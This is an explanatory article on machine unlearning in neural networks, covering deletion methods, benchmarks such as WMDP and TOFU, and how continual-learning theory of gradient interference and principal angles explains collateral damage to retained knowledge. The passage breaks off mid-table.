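# When does deleting knowledge from a neural network damage what it should keep? Machine unlearning and the theory of interference in continual learning

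## What is unlearning, and what counts as collateral damage?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training examples. A developer might want this because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, because authors object to models that recite their books, or because some of what a language model learns from scientific papers could help somebody build a weapon. The developer could retrain the network from scratch without the unwanted data, but doing this for every request is too expensive for a large language model. Researchers therefore adjust the trained network instead, which often harms knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

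Researchers in continual learning, who study networks trained on one task after another, have long dealt with a similar harm and have a theory of it. Whether that theory also explains the damage from deletion depends on what counts as damage and on how closely deletion resembles learning a new task.

A developer may want a language model to lose hazardous virology but keep general biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts such knowledge into three bands. The band to keep includes basic facts, such as that mitochondria power the cell. The band to remove includes expert virology and reverse genetics (protocols for reconstructing viruses). Removing it should put the third band, which includes knowledge such as a recipe for smallpox, out of reach.

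The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers written together as $\theta$. Training scores the model's errors with a loss $L(\theta)$, which for a language model is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ has one entry per weight and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows, so training takes small steps against it:

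$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer receives or produces for a given input. The weights stay the same from one question to the next while the activations differ. Virology and general biology therefore run through the same weights, and a step taken for the sake of one can change the answers on the other. This is interference, and its size depends on an inner product between gradients.

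Li and colleagues tested the deletion on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy on their biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam across school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model retained its knowledge of college biology but lost most of its introductory virology along with the hazardous virology, a loss that barely changed the MMLU average.

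The forget set, $D_f$, contains the examples whose influence or content should be removed. The retain set, $D_r$, represents what the network should keep, which in the textbook case is all the rest of the training data. A neighbour is an example or skill that is close to the forget set but was not targeted for removal. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates several kinds of closeness, using the Challenger disaster as the knowledge to forget. The first flight of the same shuttle is a neighbour in content. A question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres is a neighbour in form, because it is phrased like "how many seconds after liftoff". Challenger Deep, the ocean trench, shares only a word with the disaster. Two examples can also be neighbours inside the network if they produce similar activations, whether or not a reader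 would see the likeness.

### How deletion works

Most methods minimise $L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$, where the second term is the ordinary training loss on retained examples and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

Gradient ascent reverses the training step on the forget set, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, to try to undo what training did. However, the loss has no upper bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simple classifier that an example the model already gets wrong keeps changing the weights by about as much as before. In the paper's language-model tests, gradient ascent alone soon made the model produce gibberish.

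Negative preference optimization (NPO), their remedy, treats each forget example as a bad answer with no good answer paired with it. The loss for one example is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$, where $r$ is the probability the model now gives that answer divided by the probability it gave originally, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so examples already forgotten have little further effect on the model.

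Random labelling trains the model as usual but pairs the inputs to be forgotten with random wrong answers. For a language model, the replacement answer may be an invented fact or "I don't know".

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's activations instead of its answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes training that pushes the activations on forget text towards one fixed random vector and pulls those on retain text back to their values in the original model. Li and colleagues' experiment used RMU's forerunner, CUT, which pushed activations in a direction taken from the difference between those for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it.

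Four benchmarks recur in this literature. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on facts about 200 invented authors, then tests whether it can forget 2, 10 or 20 of them without forgetting the others, real authors or facts about the world. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and checks six properties, from verbatim recitation to how well the model withstands repeated unlearning requests. *WMDP* uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge adjacent to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets 200 famous people and gives the unlearning method only the person's name, with no text to forget or to keep. Its questions about neighbouring knowledge cover people and things linked from the target's Wikipedia page.

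How much a model seems to have forgotten depends a good deal on how it is questioned. Peleg and colleagues applied RMU to a small Llama model, and the share of their Challenger facts on which it could answer direct questions fell from 92% to 8%. But when they gave the model the fact and asked for the event, it still answered correctly for 96%. Low damage to neighbouring facts is unimpressive when a method has deleted so little, so damage figures should be reported alongside forgetting figures.

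### Two yardsticks for damage

Damage is a loss relative to either the original model, before deletion, or the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set.

Suppose the papers in the forget set, which are about engineered viruses, also explain in passing how an ordinary flu virus gets into a cell. The original model answers 80% of questions on that ordinary matter. A model retrained without the papers answers 70%, because some of what it would have read is missing. The unlearned model answers 55%. (The numbers are invented.) Against the original model the damage is 25 points; against the retrained model it is 15. The other 10 points are legitimate, in the sense that even a perfect deletion of those papers would have cost them. With $m$ for performance on the neighbour,

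$$m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{unlearned}} = (m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{retrained}}) + (m_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{unlearned}}).$$

The two comparisons can differ in direction as well as size. An unlearned model that scored 78% would be only slightly below the original but 8 points above the retrained model, presumably because it retains something it learned from the deleted papers. That would make the deletion incomplete for a privacy request, but a biosecurity team would probably be very pleased with the result.

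Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, reserve the term "collateral forgetting" for damage that retraining would not cause. They measured it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by deleting half the training images of couches. Models retrained without those images recognised 49.6% of couches in the test set, compared with 31.0% after gradient ascent. The gap was larger for the couches that stayed in the training data, where accuracy was 99.7% after retraining and 66.6% after gradient ascent, although accuracy over the whole test set was only 2.5 points lower than after retraining. Plain fine-tuning removed too little. It left models recognising 58.6% of the test couches, more than after retraining, and 79.0% of the deleted images, compared with 47.4% for the retrained models.

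Retrained models still recognise 47.4% of the deleted couches because they learned about couches from the other half of the images. If the aim is to remove the influence of particular images, this is the right result and 0% would be a failure, but retraining has not removed the knowledge itself. The distinction also applies to language models. Jin and colleagues point out that one fact may come from many training documents, and that finding them all is nearly impossible. A model retrained without a given list of virology papers might well have learned the hazardous parts elsewhere.

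Retraining is also noisy. The 49.6% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so a gap of two or three points from a single retrained model may be noise. For large models, there is usually no retrained model to compare against. TOFU has one because the model learns about its fictitious authors through fine-tuning, which takes little compute to repeat without the forget set. Li and colleagues could compare their virology scores only with the original model's, so we don't know how much of the loss retraining would also have caused.

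Collateral damage is a loss of performance on anything not targeted, and a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing which model it is measured against. The retrained model suits questions about whether a method deletes cleanly. Someone who has to deploy the result may reasonably compare it with the original model instead, since a user who needs introductory virology is still worse off without it, even if the retrained model has the same loss.

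### Deletion as a new task

In continual learning a network learns a sequence of tasks, as a rule without full access to the data of the earlier ones. Catastrophic forgetting is the unwanted loss of an earlier task caused by training on a later one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, credit McCloskey and Cohen with first describing it formally, and define its size as an average over tasks. If $\theta_t$ are the weights just after task $t$, $X_t$ is that task's test set and $T$ is the last task, then, with $L$ read as a loss,

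$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[L(\theta_T, X_t) - L(\theta_t, X_t)\big].$$

Unlearning can be treated as a sequence of two tasks, where the old task is everything the network should retain and the new task is the deletion step. $F$ is then the rise in loss on retained material between the original model and the unlearned one, which is collateral damage measured against the original model. This correspondence lets us apply theorems about forgetting to deletion. *PURGE* (Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) calls the two fields dual problems and reuses a continual-learning algorithm for unlearning. It replaces the new task's gradient with the gradient of the deletion objective, and the old task's gradient with the gradient on retained data. The algorithm then removes the part of each update that conflicts with the retained-data gradient.

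The formula also sets the baseline, because continual learning compares a network with its earlier self. A bound on $F$ therefore limits change from the original model, but it doesn't show how close the network is to the retrained one. In the flu example, a method that held $F$ at zero on the neighbour questions would keep all 80%, including the 10 points that came from the deleted papers.

The correspondence is imperfect in two places. First, deletion rules out an answer without supplying another for the network to fit. A new task does supply correct answers, and as the network learns them, the loss approaches its minimum and the gradient shrinks toward zero. Each of the methods above compensates for the missing target with an unbounded loss, a random label or a random direction in activation space, and the choice affects neighbouring knowledge. The ideal target would be the retrained model's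 predictions, which nobody has without retraining.

Dolgova and Stich attribute part of the damage to this gap, which they call target mismatch. A random label on a deleted couch contradicts the labels on the remaining couches, and the contradiction spreads to images with similar activations. To test this, they trained a small auxiliary network on the retained images nearest the forget set and used its predictions as targets. Accuracy on the retained couches was 97.4%, compared with 88.2% with random labels and 99.7% after retraining. This is decent evidence that the invented target does some of the harm, at least for one kind of image classifier and a fairly uniform forget set. A theorem that assumes some setting of the weights can satisfy both tasks may therefore not apply here, since the made-up answers may contradict the retained ones.

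The other imperfection is the size of the old task. In continual learning, the earlier tasks form a list and each has a test set, whereas in deletion the old task is everything else the model knows, which Peleg and colleagues stress nobody can enumerate. In practice, a retain set is a sample of that knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, builds one from material close to the forget set (harmless academic texts for WMDP) and general text from Wikipedia. Any guarantee computed from such a sample extends to the model's other knowledge only as far as that knowledge resembles the sample.

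Li and colleagues' virology result is an example. They had collected a retain set of ordinary biology papers, but their method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on text too similar to the deleted material made the model relearn it. They used general Wikipedia text instead, so nothing in the retain term specifically protected introductory virology.

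## How does deleting one fact change the answer to another?

When Li and colleagues trained their model to forget hazardous virology, it also lost introductory virology. A short calculation shows how changing a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another.

Take a network with a single output $h(x;\theta)$, for instance the score it gives to the right answer to question $x$. The output gradient $\nabla h(x;\theta)$ is the direction in the space of weights that raises this score fastest. (The gradient of the loss is a different thing, because it also depends on which answer the trainer wants.) If the weights move by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the score on a question $x_q$ changes by about $\langle \nabla h(x_q), \Delta\theta\rangle$. A training step on the example $x_f$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$, and by the chain rule $\nabla L = e_f\,\nabla h(x_f)$, where $e_f$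 is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, $e_f$ is simply the output minus the target. Putting the two together,

$$\Delta h(x_q) \approx -\eta\, e_f\, \langle \nabla h(x_q), \nabla h(x_f)\rangle.$$

Gradient ascent drops the minus sign. The approximation ignores curvature, so it gets worse as the step gets larger.

The same formula with $x_q = x_f$ gives the change in the deleted answer itself. Dividing one by the other,

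$$\frac{\Delta h(x_q)}{\Delta h(x_f)} \approx \frac{\langle \nabla h(x_q), \nabla h(x_f)\rangle}{\|\nabla h(x_f)\|^2}.$$

The step size and the loss cancel out of the ratio of damage to forgetting. A smaller step therefore doesn't improve the ratio, since halving the step halves both the damage and the forgetting.

### Three vectors

In a linear model, $h(x;\theta) = \langle\theta, x\rangle$, the output gradient is the input $x$ itself and the rule is exact. Let the example to delete be $x_f = (1, 0)$, a near neighbour $x_q = (0.8, 0.6)$ and an unrelated example $x_d = (0, 1)$, all of length 1. Their inner products are:

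| | $x_f$ | $x_q$ | $x_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_f$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $x_q$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $x_d$ | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Training on $x_f$ alone can only move $\theta$ along $x_f$. To lower the output on $x_f$ by 1, it has to subtract $(1,0)$ from $\theta$, which lowers the output on $x_q$ by 0.8 and leaves the output on $x_d$ unchanged. Other changes to $\theta$ would also lower the output on $x_f$ by 1, and projection methods search for those that don't change the output on $x_q$.

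Deletion would be easy if every pair of training examples were related as $x_f$ and $x_d$ are. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves something close to this for linear models and two-layer networks. When the training examples are nearly orthogonal, one gradient-ascent step of the right size brings the model close to the classifier that separates the retained examples by the widest margin. Training without the deleted examples would tend to lead to the same classifier.

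The rule also partly predicts what happens in a language model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on news articles and on personal details from Enron emails. They then made the model unlearn some of the personal details and measured how far its log-probability fell on the others. Under gradient ascent, the drop on an untargeted detail correlated at 0.73 with the inner product between that detail's loss gradient and the average loss gradient of the targeted details. Under NPO, the correlation was 0.55. Similarity of activations was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.36 at best, and links in the network of who emailed whom did not predict the drop.

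This is close to a direct test, because the inner product of two loss gradients predicts, to first order, how much one loss rises under gradient ascent on the other. But a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half the variance unexplained. All the Enron questions also followed one template ("Tell me the [PII type] of [PERSON]"), so the untargeted details were similar in form to the targeted ones, and the result may not carry over to more varied knowledge.

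### From pairs of examples to whole tasks

For a general network, the table of inner products between output gradients is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the output gradients, so the three-vector arithmetic applies exactly. In a finite-width network, the kernel changes as the weights change.

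Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, assumed a constant kernel and asked how much a whole task loses when the network learns another. Carried over to deletion, with the retained examples as the old task, their calculation starts by stacking the output gradients of the retained examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi_r$, and those of the forget set as $\Phi_f$. A singular value decomposition, $\Phi_r = U_r\Sigma_r V_r^\top$, separates such a matrix into a set of perpendicular directions in weight space (the columns of $V_r$) and the strength with which the examples depend on each (the diagonal of $\Sigma_r$). The NTK overlap matrix is

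$$O = V_r^\top V_f.$$

The overlap matrix contains the inner products between the directions in weight space that the retained outputs depend on and the directions in which training on the forget set can move the weights. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces these directions span. If the matrix is zero, training on the forget set does not change any retained output.

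Doan and colleagues measure forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the old task's outputs. For one old task and one new one, their theorem gives

$$\|\Delta h(X_r)\|^2 = \|\Sigma_r\, O\, M\, \tilde y\|^2, \qquad M = \Sigma_f(\Sigma_f^2 + \lambda I)^{-1}U_f^\top,$$

where $\tilde y$ is the gap between the new targets and the network's current outputs, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The formula assumes squared loss and training that runs to its end. It says that retained outputs move a lot when they depend strongly on a direction, when that direction overlaps with the forget set, and when the new targets demand a large change along it. In deletion somebody invents those targets, so $\tilde y$ is partly a choice.

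If $x_q$ is the only retained example, there is no weight decay, and the target moves $x_f$ by 1, then the overlap matrix is the single number 0.8 and the forgetting is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, which matches the direct calculation.

Doan and colleagues also derive a simpler upper bound,

$$\|\Delta h(X_r)\|^2 \le \sigma_1^2\,\cos^2\theta_1\,\|M\tilde y\|^2,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest entry of $\Sigma_r$ and $\theta_1$ the smallest principal angle. The bound can be loose. If $x_d$ joins the retained examples, the forgetting stays at 0.64, because $x_d$ doesn't move. But $x_q$ and $x_d$ together span the whole plane, $x_f$ included, so $\theta_1$ is 0 and the bound rises to 1.6. A varied retain set will tend to have this effect, which makes a small angle poor evidence that any particular piece of knowledge is in danger.

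To check the bound, they trained a network on fifteen tasks in sequence, each using handwritten digits from the MNIST collection rotated by a different angle. Accuracy on the first task dropped less when the largest value in the overlap matrix was smaller. They also found that the kernel kept changing throughout the MNIST sequences, so this relationship held even though the bound assumes a fixed kernel.

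### Whole unlearning runs in linear models

Doan and colleagues compare a network with an earlier version of itself, while Dolgova and Stich compare it with the retrained model and follow complete runs of two unlearning methods.

Their first proposition concerns gradient ascent on one deleted point in linear regression. It assumes more examples than dimensions, Gaussian inputs, responses that really are linear in the inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a start from the least-squares solution. With squared loss, each ascent step multiplies the error on the deleted point by the factor $\rho = 1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. A retained point $x_q$ receives a share of every one of these increases in proportion to $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$. After $T$ steps its expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by

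$$\sigma^2\,(\rho^{T}-1)^2\,\frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2}{\|x_f\|^4},$$

plus a remainder that shrinks like $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows.

The inner product appears squared because the errors on the two points are almost independent. A shift in the output on $x_q$ is then about as likely to correct an error as to worsen one, so these effects cancel on average and leave only the square of the shift. Deletion therefore damages an example pointing the opposite way from $x_f$ as much as one pointing the same way.

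The number of ascent steps also matters. With a step size of 0.05 and the three vectors from earlier, the neighbour's excess loss is about $1.6\sigma^2$ after 10 steps and $21\sigma^2$ after 20, while $x_d$ has none to leading order. If the model had fitted the deleted point exactly, the error on that point would be zero and ascent would never start. Squared loss on noisy data is unusual in this respect, and large networks often fit their training data very closely.

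The second proposition deals with random labels, in a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes. Here the input has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, the examples are linearly independent, and both the original and the retrained model reproduce the same scores on the retained examples. At every step each deleted example gets a fresh label from a fair coin. Write $z$ for the score before the model turns it into a probability (the logit), and $X_F$ for the matrix whose rows are the deleted examples. Without weight decay, the logit of a retained example ends up away from its retrained value by

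$$\alpha_q^\top\left(z_F^{\text{end}} - z_F^{\text{start}}\right), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1}X_F x_q.$$

The entries of $\alpha_q$ are the weights that bring a mixture of deleted examples closest to $x_q$. This mixture is the projection of $x_q$ onto the span of the forget set. When the deleted logits change, the logit of $x_q$ changes by the sum of those changes, weighted by $\alpha_q$. Suppose $x_f$ and $x_q$ are the only training examples, both have a logit of 3, and the weight on $x_f$ is 0.8. If training on random labels lowers the logit of $x_f$ to 0, the logit of $x_q$ falls by 2.4, and its probability drops from 95% to 65%.

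Weight decay also shrinks all logits. If a run with weight decay continues until it converges, the expected logit of every input goes to zero and the model performs at chance on all of them.

Most practical methods therefore train on retained data while deleting, and the third proposition covers this case. It keeps the assumptions of the second, lets weight decay go to zero, and assumes that fine-tuning covers the entire retain set. With long enough training, the expected logit on every retained example then approaches its value under retraining. The logit on an unseen input can still differ. If the retrained model has the smallest-norm weights that fit the retained data, and the unseen input is a mixture of retained and deleted examples, $x = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$, its logit differs from the retrained model's by $-\langle\theta_{\text{retrained}}, X_F^\top v_F\rangle$.

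The vectors show that deleting one fact can change the model's output on an input it has never seen. Let $x_f$ be deleted, let $x_q$ be retained with a logit of 2, and let $x_d$ be the unseen input. Retraining gives $\theta = 2x_q = (1.6, 1.2)$, so the logit on $x_d$ is 1.2. Random labels combined with fine-tuning require a logit of 0 on $x_f$ and 2 on $x_q$. The only solution is $\theta = (0, 3.33)$, so the logit on $x_d$ is 3.33 instead of 1.2.

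Deletion had no direct effect on $x_d$, but the answer for $x_d$ is now off by 2.13 because repairing $x_q$ required a change along the direction that the two inputs share. Dolgova and Stich attribute the leftover error to the part of an input that lies in the span of the forget set. This is correct if "part" means the share $v_F$ in the mixture, which can be large even for an input orthogonal to everything deleted.

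### Digits and couches

To test whether the geometry appears in real networks, Dolgova and Stich first removed the digit 9 from a classifier trained on MNIST. They used either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps of random labelling without any repair. Under both methods, over ten repetitions, the digits whose activations were closer to those of the 9s lost more accuracy relative to retraining.

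The couch experiment is harder because it deletes only half of the couch images. The classifier was ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network. Each image's similarity to the deleted couches was the cosine between its activations in the second-to-last layer and the average activations for those couches. The unlearned and retrained models differed most on the most similar images, in both the retain set and the test set.

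After gradient ascent, the model still recognised 68.6% of the deleted couches, only two points more than its score on the retained ones. The method lowered accuracy on both halves of the class about equally. The inner-product rule would predict this, because randomly splitting one class gives two halves with similar activations, so an update that changes the output for one half changes it almost as much for the other. Compared with a retrained model, this one recognised too many of the deleted couches and far too few of the retained ones, so stopping gradient ascent earlier or later could not have fixed both errors.

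When 90% of the couch examples were deleted, the retrained models still recognised 98.8% of those left in the training set. Models recognised 32.4% of them after gradient ascent and 68.0% after random labelling.

### A better target for the deleted examples

Dolgova and Stich's remedy follows from the third proposition. If fine-tuning can't correct the error that bad targets on the forget set spread to unseen inputs, the targets themselves have to be better. Local Teacher Distillation gets them from a small auxiliary network, in four steps:

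1. Find the 1,000 retained images whose activations are most similar to the average of the deleted ones.
2. Train a small 8-layer network, the teacher, on those images with their true labels.
3. Run the teacher on the deleted images and keep its three most probable classes for each, with their probabilities.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the retained images with their true labels and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities.

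The number 1,000 came from a trial run of the inner-product rule. One ascent step on a copy of the model showed how similar an image had to be before accuracy on it dropped sharply. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

After half the couch images were deleted, the model recognised 53.4% of the deleted ones, and the method came closest overall to retraining among the seven compared. In the same test on oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks, it came closest to retraining for all five when results were averaged over accuracy and a test for traces of the deleted images. On accuracy within the affected class alone, it came first for three and second for two. With 90% of the couch images deleted, the model recognised only 75.6% of the retained ones, 23 points below retraining, though this was still better than random labels.

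One control experiment used teachers trained on randomly chosen retained images or on the least similar ones. These teachers recognised essentially none of the deleted couches, so their targets were far from what retraining would predict. Yet the final models still recognised 97.6% and 96.2% of the retained couches, respectively, compared with 97.4% when the teacher was trained on the nearest images. Accuracy on retained couches therefore hardly depended on the quality of the target, so the better target cannot explain most of the nine-point advantage over random labelling. The random-label runs also used a different optimiser (switching it did not help them) and other learning rates. Plain fine-tuning, which sets no target on the deleted images, also lowered accuracy on the retained couches by 4.5 points.

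The third proposition predicts that the target should matter for unseen images instead. Models recognised 43.0% of the test couches with the nearest-image teacher and about 38% with the other two, against 49.6% after retraining. With five runs each and a spread of four to six points between runs, the five-point gap between teachers is only weak support. The results across classes also fit the prediction. In all six, Local Teacher Distillation fell further short of retraining on test images of the affected class than on retained ones. For sharks, the shortfall was 12.5 points on test images and 2.5 on retained ones.

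They also ran the comparison on a small transformer that reads house numbers from street photographs. When they used gradient ascent to delete half the 9s, the model still recognised every 9 it was meant to forget. When they used it to delete 90% of the 9s, accuracy on all the retained digits fell to 54%, with very large differences between runs. An error that multiplies at each step would behave like this, staying negligible for a while and then growing rapidly, but they did not test that explanation. With Local Teacher Distillation, the model still recognised 100% of the retained 9s after the 50% deletion and 93% after the 90% deletion.

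### What linear models leave out

In a linear model, the vectors $x_f$ and $x_q$ never change. In a network, the output gradients depend on the weights, so deletion changes the same table of inner products that determines its effect on other answers. So far, the evidence on how much this matters for large models comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compares kernels before and after fine-tuning LLaMA 3-8B on yes-or-no questions and finds that the kernel changes early in training, by an amount that depends on the task. The paper therefore uses the theory to predict which designs will work, not as an exact description. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) also finds that the kernel changes during fine-tuning, but that its direction, with the table read as one long vector, stays very stable.

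That second finding is reassuring because if all entries of the table grow or shrink together, the ratio of damage to forgetting stays the same. The damage would fall on different facts only if the entries changed relative to one another.

A developer can also keep the network closer to its linear approximation by penalizing movement away from the original weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds this penalty and bounds the distance between the fine-tuned network's outputs and those of the approximation. The bound loosens as training goes on. It also requires squared loss and a training loss that never rises, but gradient ascent raises the loss on purpose. Kernels measured during ordinary fine-tuning therefore may not describe a long ascent run as well.

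Linear regression also gives each question a single number as its answer, whereas a language model spreads probability over a whole vocabulary. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the one-step analysis to this case. In the form given by *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the rule for the log-probabilities $\log\pi$ of all possible next words is

$$\Delta\log\pi(x_q) \approx -\eta\,A(x_q)\,K(x_q,x_f)\,G(x_f).$$

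$G$ replaces the error $e_f$ and has one entry per word. $K is still the kernel, but it now has an entry for every pair of words. The new factor $A$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities add up to one, so lowering one word's probability raises the probability of others.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which gradient ascent on one answer moves probability away from the unlikely answers and onto those that were already likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the developer wants to suppress the third. One ascent step of size 1 on the three scores changes the probabilities to 83%, 14% and 2%. The second answer loses almost a third of its probability although it was not the target, and the model becomes more confident in the first without having learned anything that supports it. This damage occurs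 within a single question, and the kernel then carries the same distorted change to every question whose output gradients overlap with this one's.

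## Does greater similarity always mean greater damage?

By the inner-product rule, changing one answer moves another more when their output gradients overlap more. This suggests that similar answers suffer most, and Doan and colleagues conclude from their bound that forgetting grows as two tasks align. For the same kind of model, however, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) found in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* that learning a new task once can do the most damage when the two tasks overlap about halfway, and that tasks with the same inputs do each other no harm. Their result assumes that one model could answer both tasks correctly, an assumption that deletion tends to violate.

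### Training as projection

We return to the linear model, but now write its weights as $w$ because $\theta$ will stand for an angle. If the model has more weights than a task has independent examples, many settings of the weights fit the task perfectly. These settings form a flat solution set, such as a line or a plane. Gradient descent on squared error, run to convergence, ends at the point in this set nearest to where it started. Training on a task therefore projects the weights onto that task's solution set, and switching back and forth between tasks is called alternating projection.

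Evron and colleagues assume that the solution sets of all tasks share a point $w^\star$ of length at most 1. If $P_t$ is the projection onto the directions that have no effect on the outputs of task $t$, then training on that task gives

$$w_t - w^\star = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^\star).$$

A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never get further from $w^\star$, but they can still leave the solution set of an older task. With suitably scaled inputs, the squared error on the older task is at most the squared distance from the weights to that task's solution set.

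The simplest case has two weights and one example per task, each of length 1. Both solution sets are then lines, which cross at $w^\star$ at the same angle $\theta$ as the two inputs. Suppose training on the old task has left the weights on its line, at distance 1 from the crossing. Training on the new task moves them straight across to the other line, where their distance from the crossing is $\cos\theta$. They now lie $\cos\theta\sin\theta$ away from the old line, so the squared error on the old example is

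$$\sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta.$$

This is about 0.03 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 45 degrees and 0.03 again at 80 degrees. At 80 degrees, the new training hardly affects the old output. At 10 degrees, moving the weights would affect the old output strongly, but weights that fit the old task already nearly fit the new one, so they barely move. At 45 degrees, the weights have to move a fair distance, and much of that movement changes the old output.

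A task with many examples spans a subspace, and principal angles describe how much two subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Two pages of an open book share the spine, so their first principal angle is 0, and the second is the angle between the pages.

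Evron and colleagues prove that learning a new task leaves the old one intact, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. For a model that alternates between two tasks, for $k$ rounds of training in total, they prove the bound

$$F(k) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\max_i\,(\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}\,\sin^2\theta_i,$$

where $k$ is even and the maximum runs over the non-zero principal angles. The factor of one half is there because $F$ averages the error over both tasks, and the model has just fitted one of them perfectly. Learning each task once means $k=2$.

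This expression is largest when $\sin^2\theta = 1/k$, which gives an angle of 45 degrees after one pass through the two tasks, 13 after ten and 4 after a hundred. Each projection shortens the distance to the crossing by a factor of $\cos\theta$, so the error shrinks quickly at large angles and very slowly at small ones. Forgetting between similar tasks therefore starts small but lasts longest. The worst case also falls with repetition, roughly as $1/(2e(k-1))$, from 0.125 after one pass to 0.009 after ten.

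For $T$ tasks in a fixed cycle, with $T$ at least 3, the worst-case forgetting after enough cycles is between $T^2/(24ek)$ and $T^2/\sqrt{k}$. It is also at most $(d-r_{\max})\,T^2/(2k)$, which is the tighter upper limit when $k$ is large. Here $d$ is the number of weights and $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent examples in any task. If the order is random, the expected forgetting is at most $9(d-r_{\text{avg}})/k$, where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average number of independent examples per task.

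That protection requires repetition. Evron and colleagues construct a long sequence in which most tasks are almost the same as the first, and the rest turn away from it in small steps until the last is nearly perpendicular to it. Each step is so small that the weights stay almost as far from $w^\star$ as they began. By the end, the weights fit the last task, but their error on most of the earlier ones is nearly the maximum possible, even though every task closely resembled the one before it.

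The disagreement with Doan and colleagues comes from their loose bound, which uses only the smallest principal angle. For two tasks without weight decay, the two groups' exact formulas agree up to a factor of one half. Evron and colleagues give an example in which the new task contains the old task's only input, with the same label, plus one further input. The smallest angle is 0 and the bound allows forgetting of up to 0.25, but actual forgetting is 0 because learning the new task also fits the old input.

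The damage also depends on the gap between the new targets and the model's current outputs. Doan and colleagues note that without a gap, the model learns nothing new and so forgets nothing. In the two-line case, the gap is $\sin\theta$, and the damage is $\cos^2\theta$ times the gap squared. Greater similarity raises $\cos^2\theta$ but shrinks the gap.

### Similar inputs, different answers

The gap shrinks only if similar inputs have similar answers. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, varies the two separately. In this model a few hidden variables $s$ generate both the input, $x = As$, and the correct output, $y = Bs$, and each task has its own $A$ and $B$. Feature similarity $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the two tasks' matrices $A$, and readout similarity $\rho_b$ is the correlation between their matrices $B$. When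 there are far fewer hidden variables than inputs, the average error on the old task after learning the new one is

$$E = \rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1),$$

on a scale where an untrained network has an error of 1. (Hiratani states the result as retention, which is $1-E$.) The formula gives these errors:

| | $\rho_a = 0.25$ | $\rho_a = 0.5$ | $\rho_a = 0.75$ | $\rho_a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
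| $\rho_b = 1$ (same answers) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| $\rho_b = 0.9$ | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
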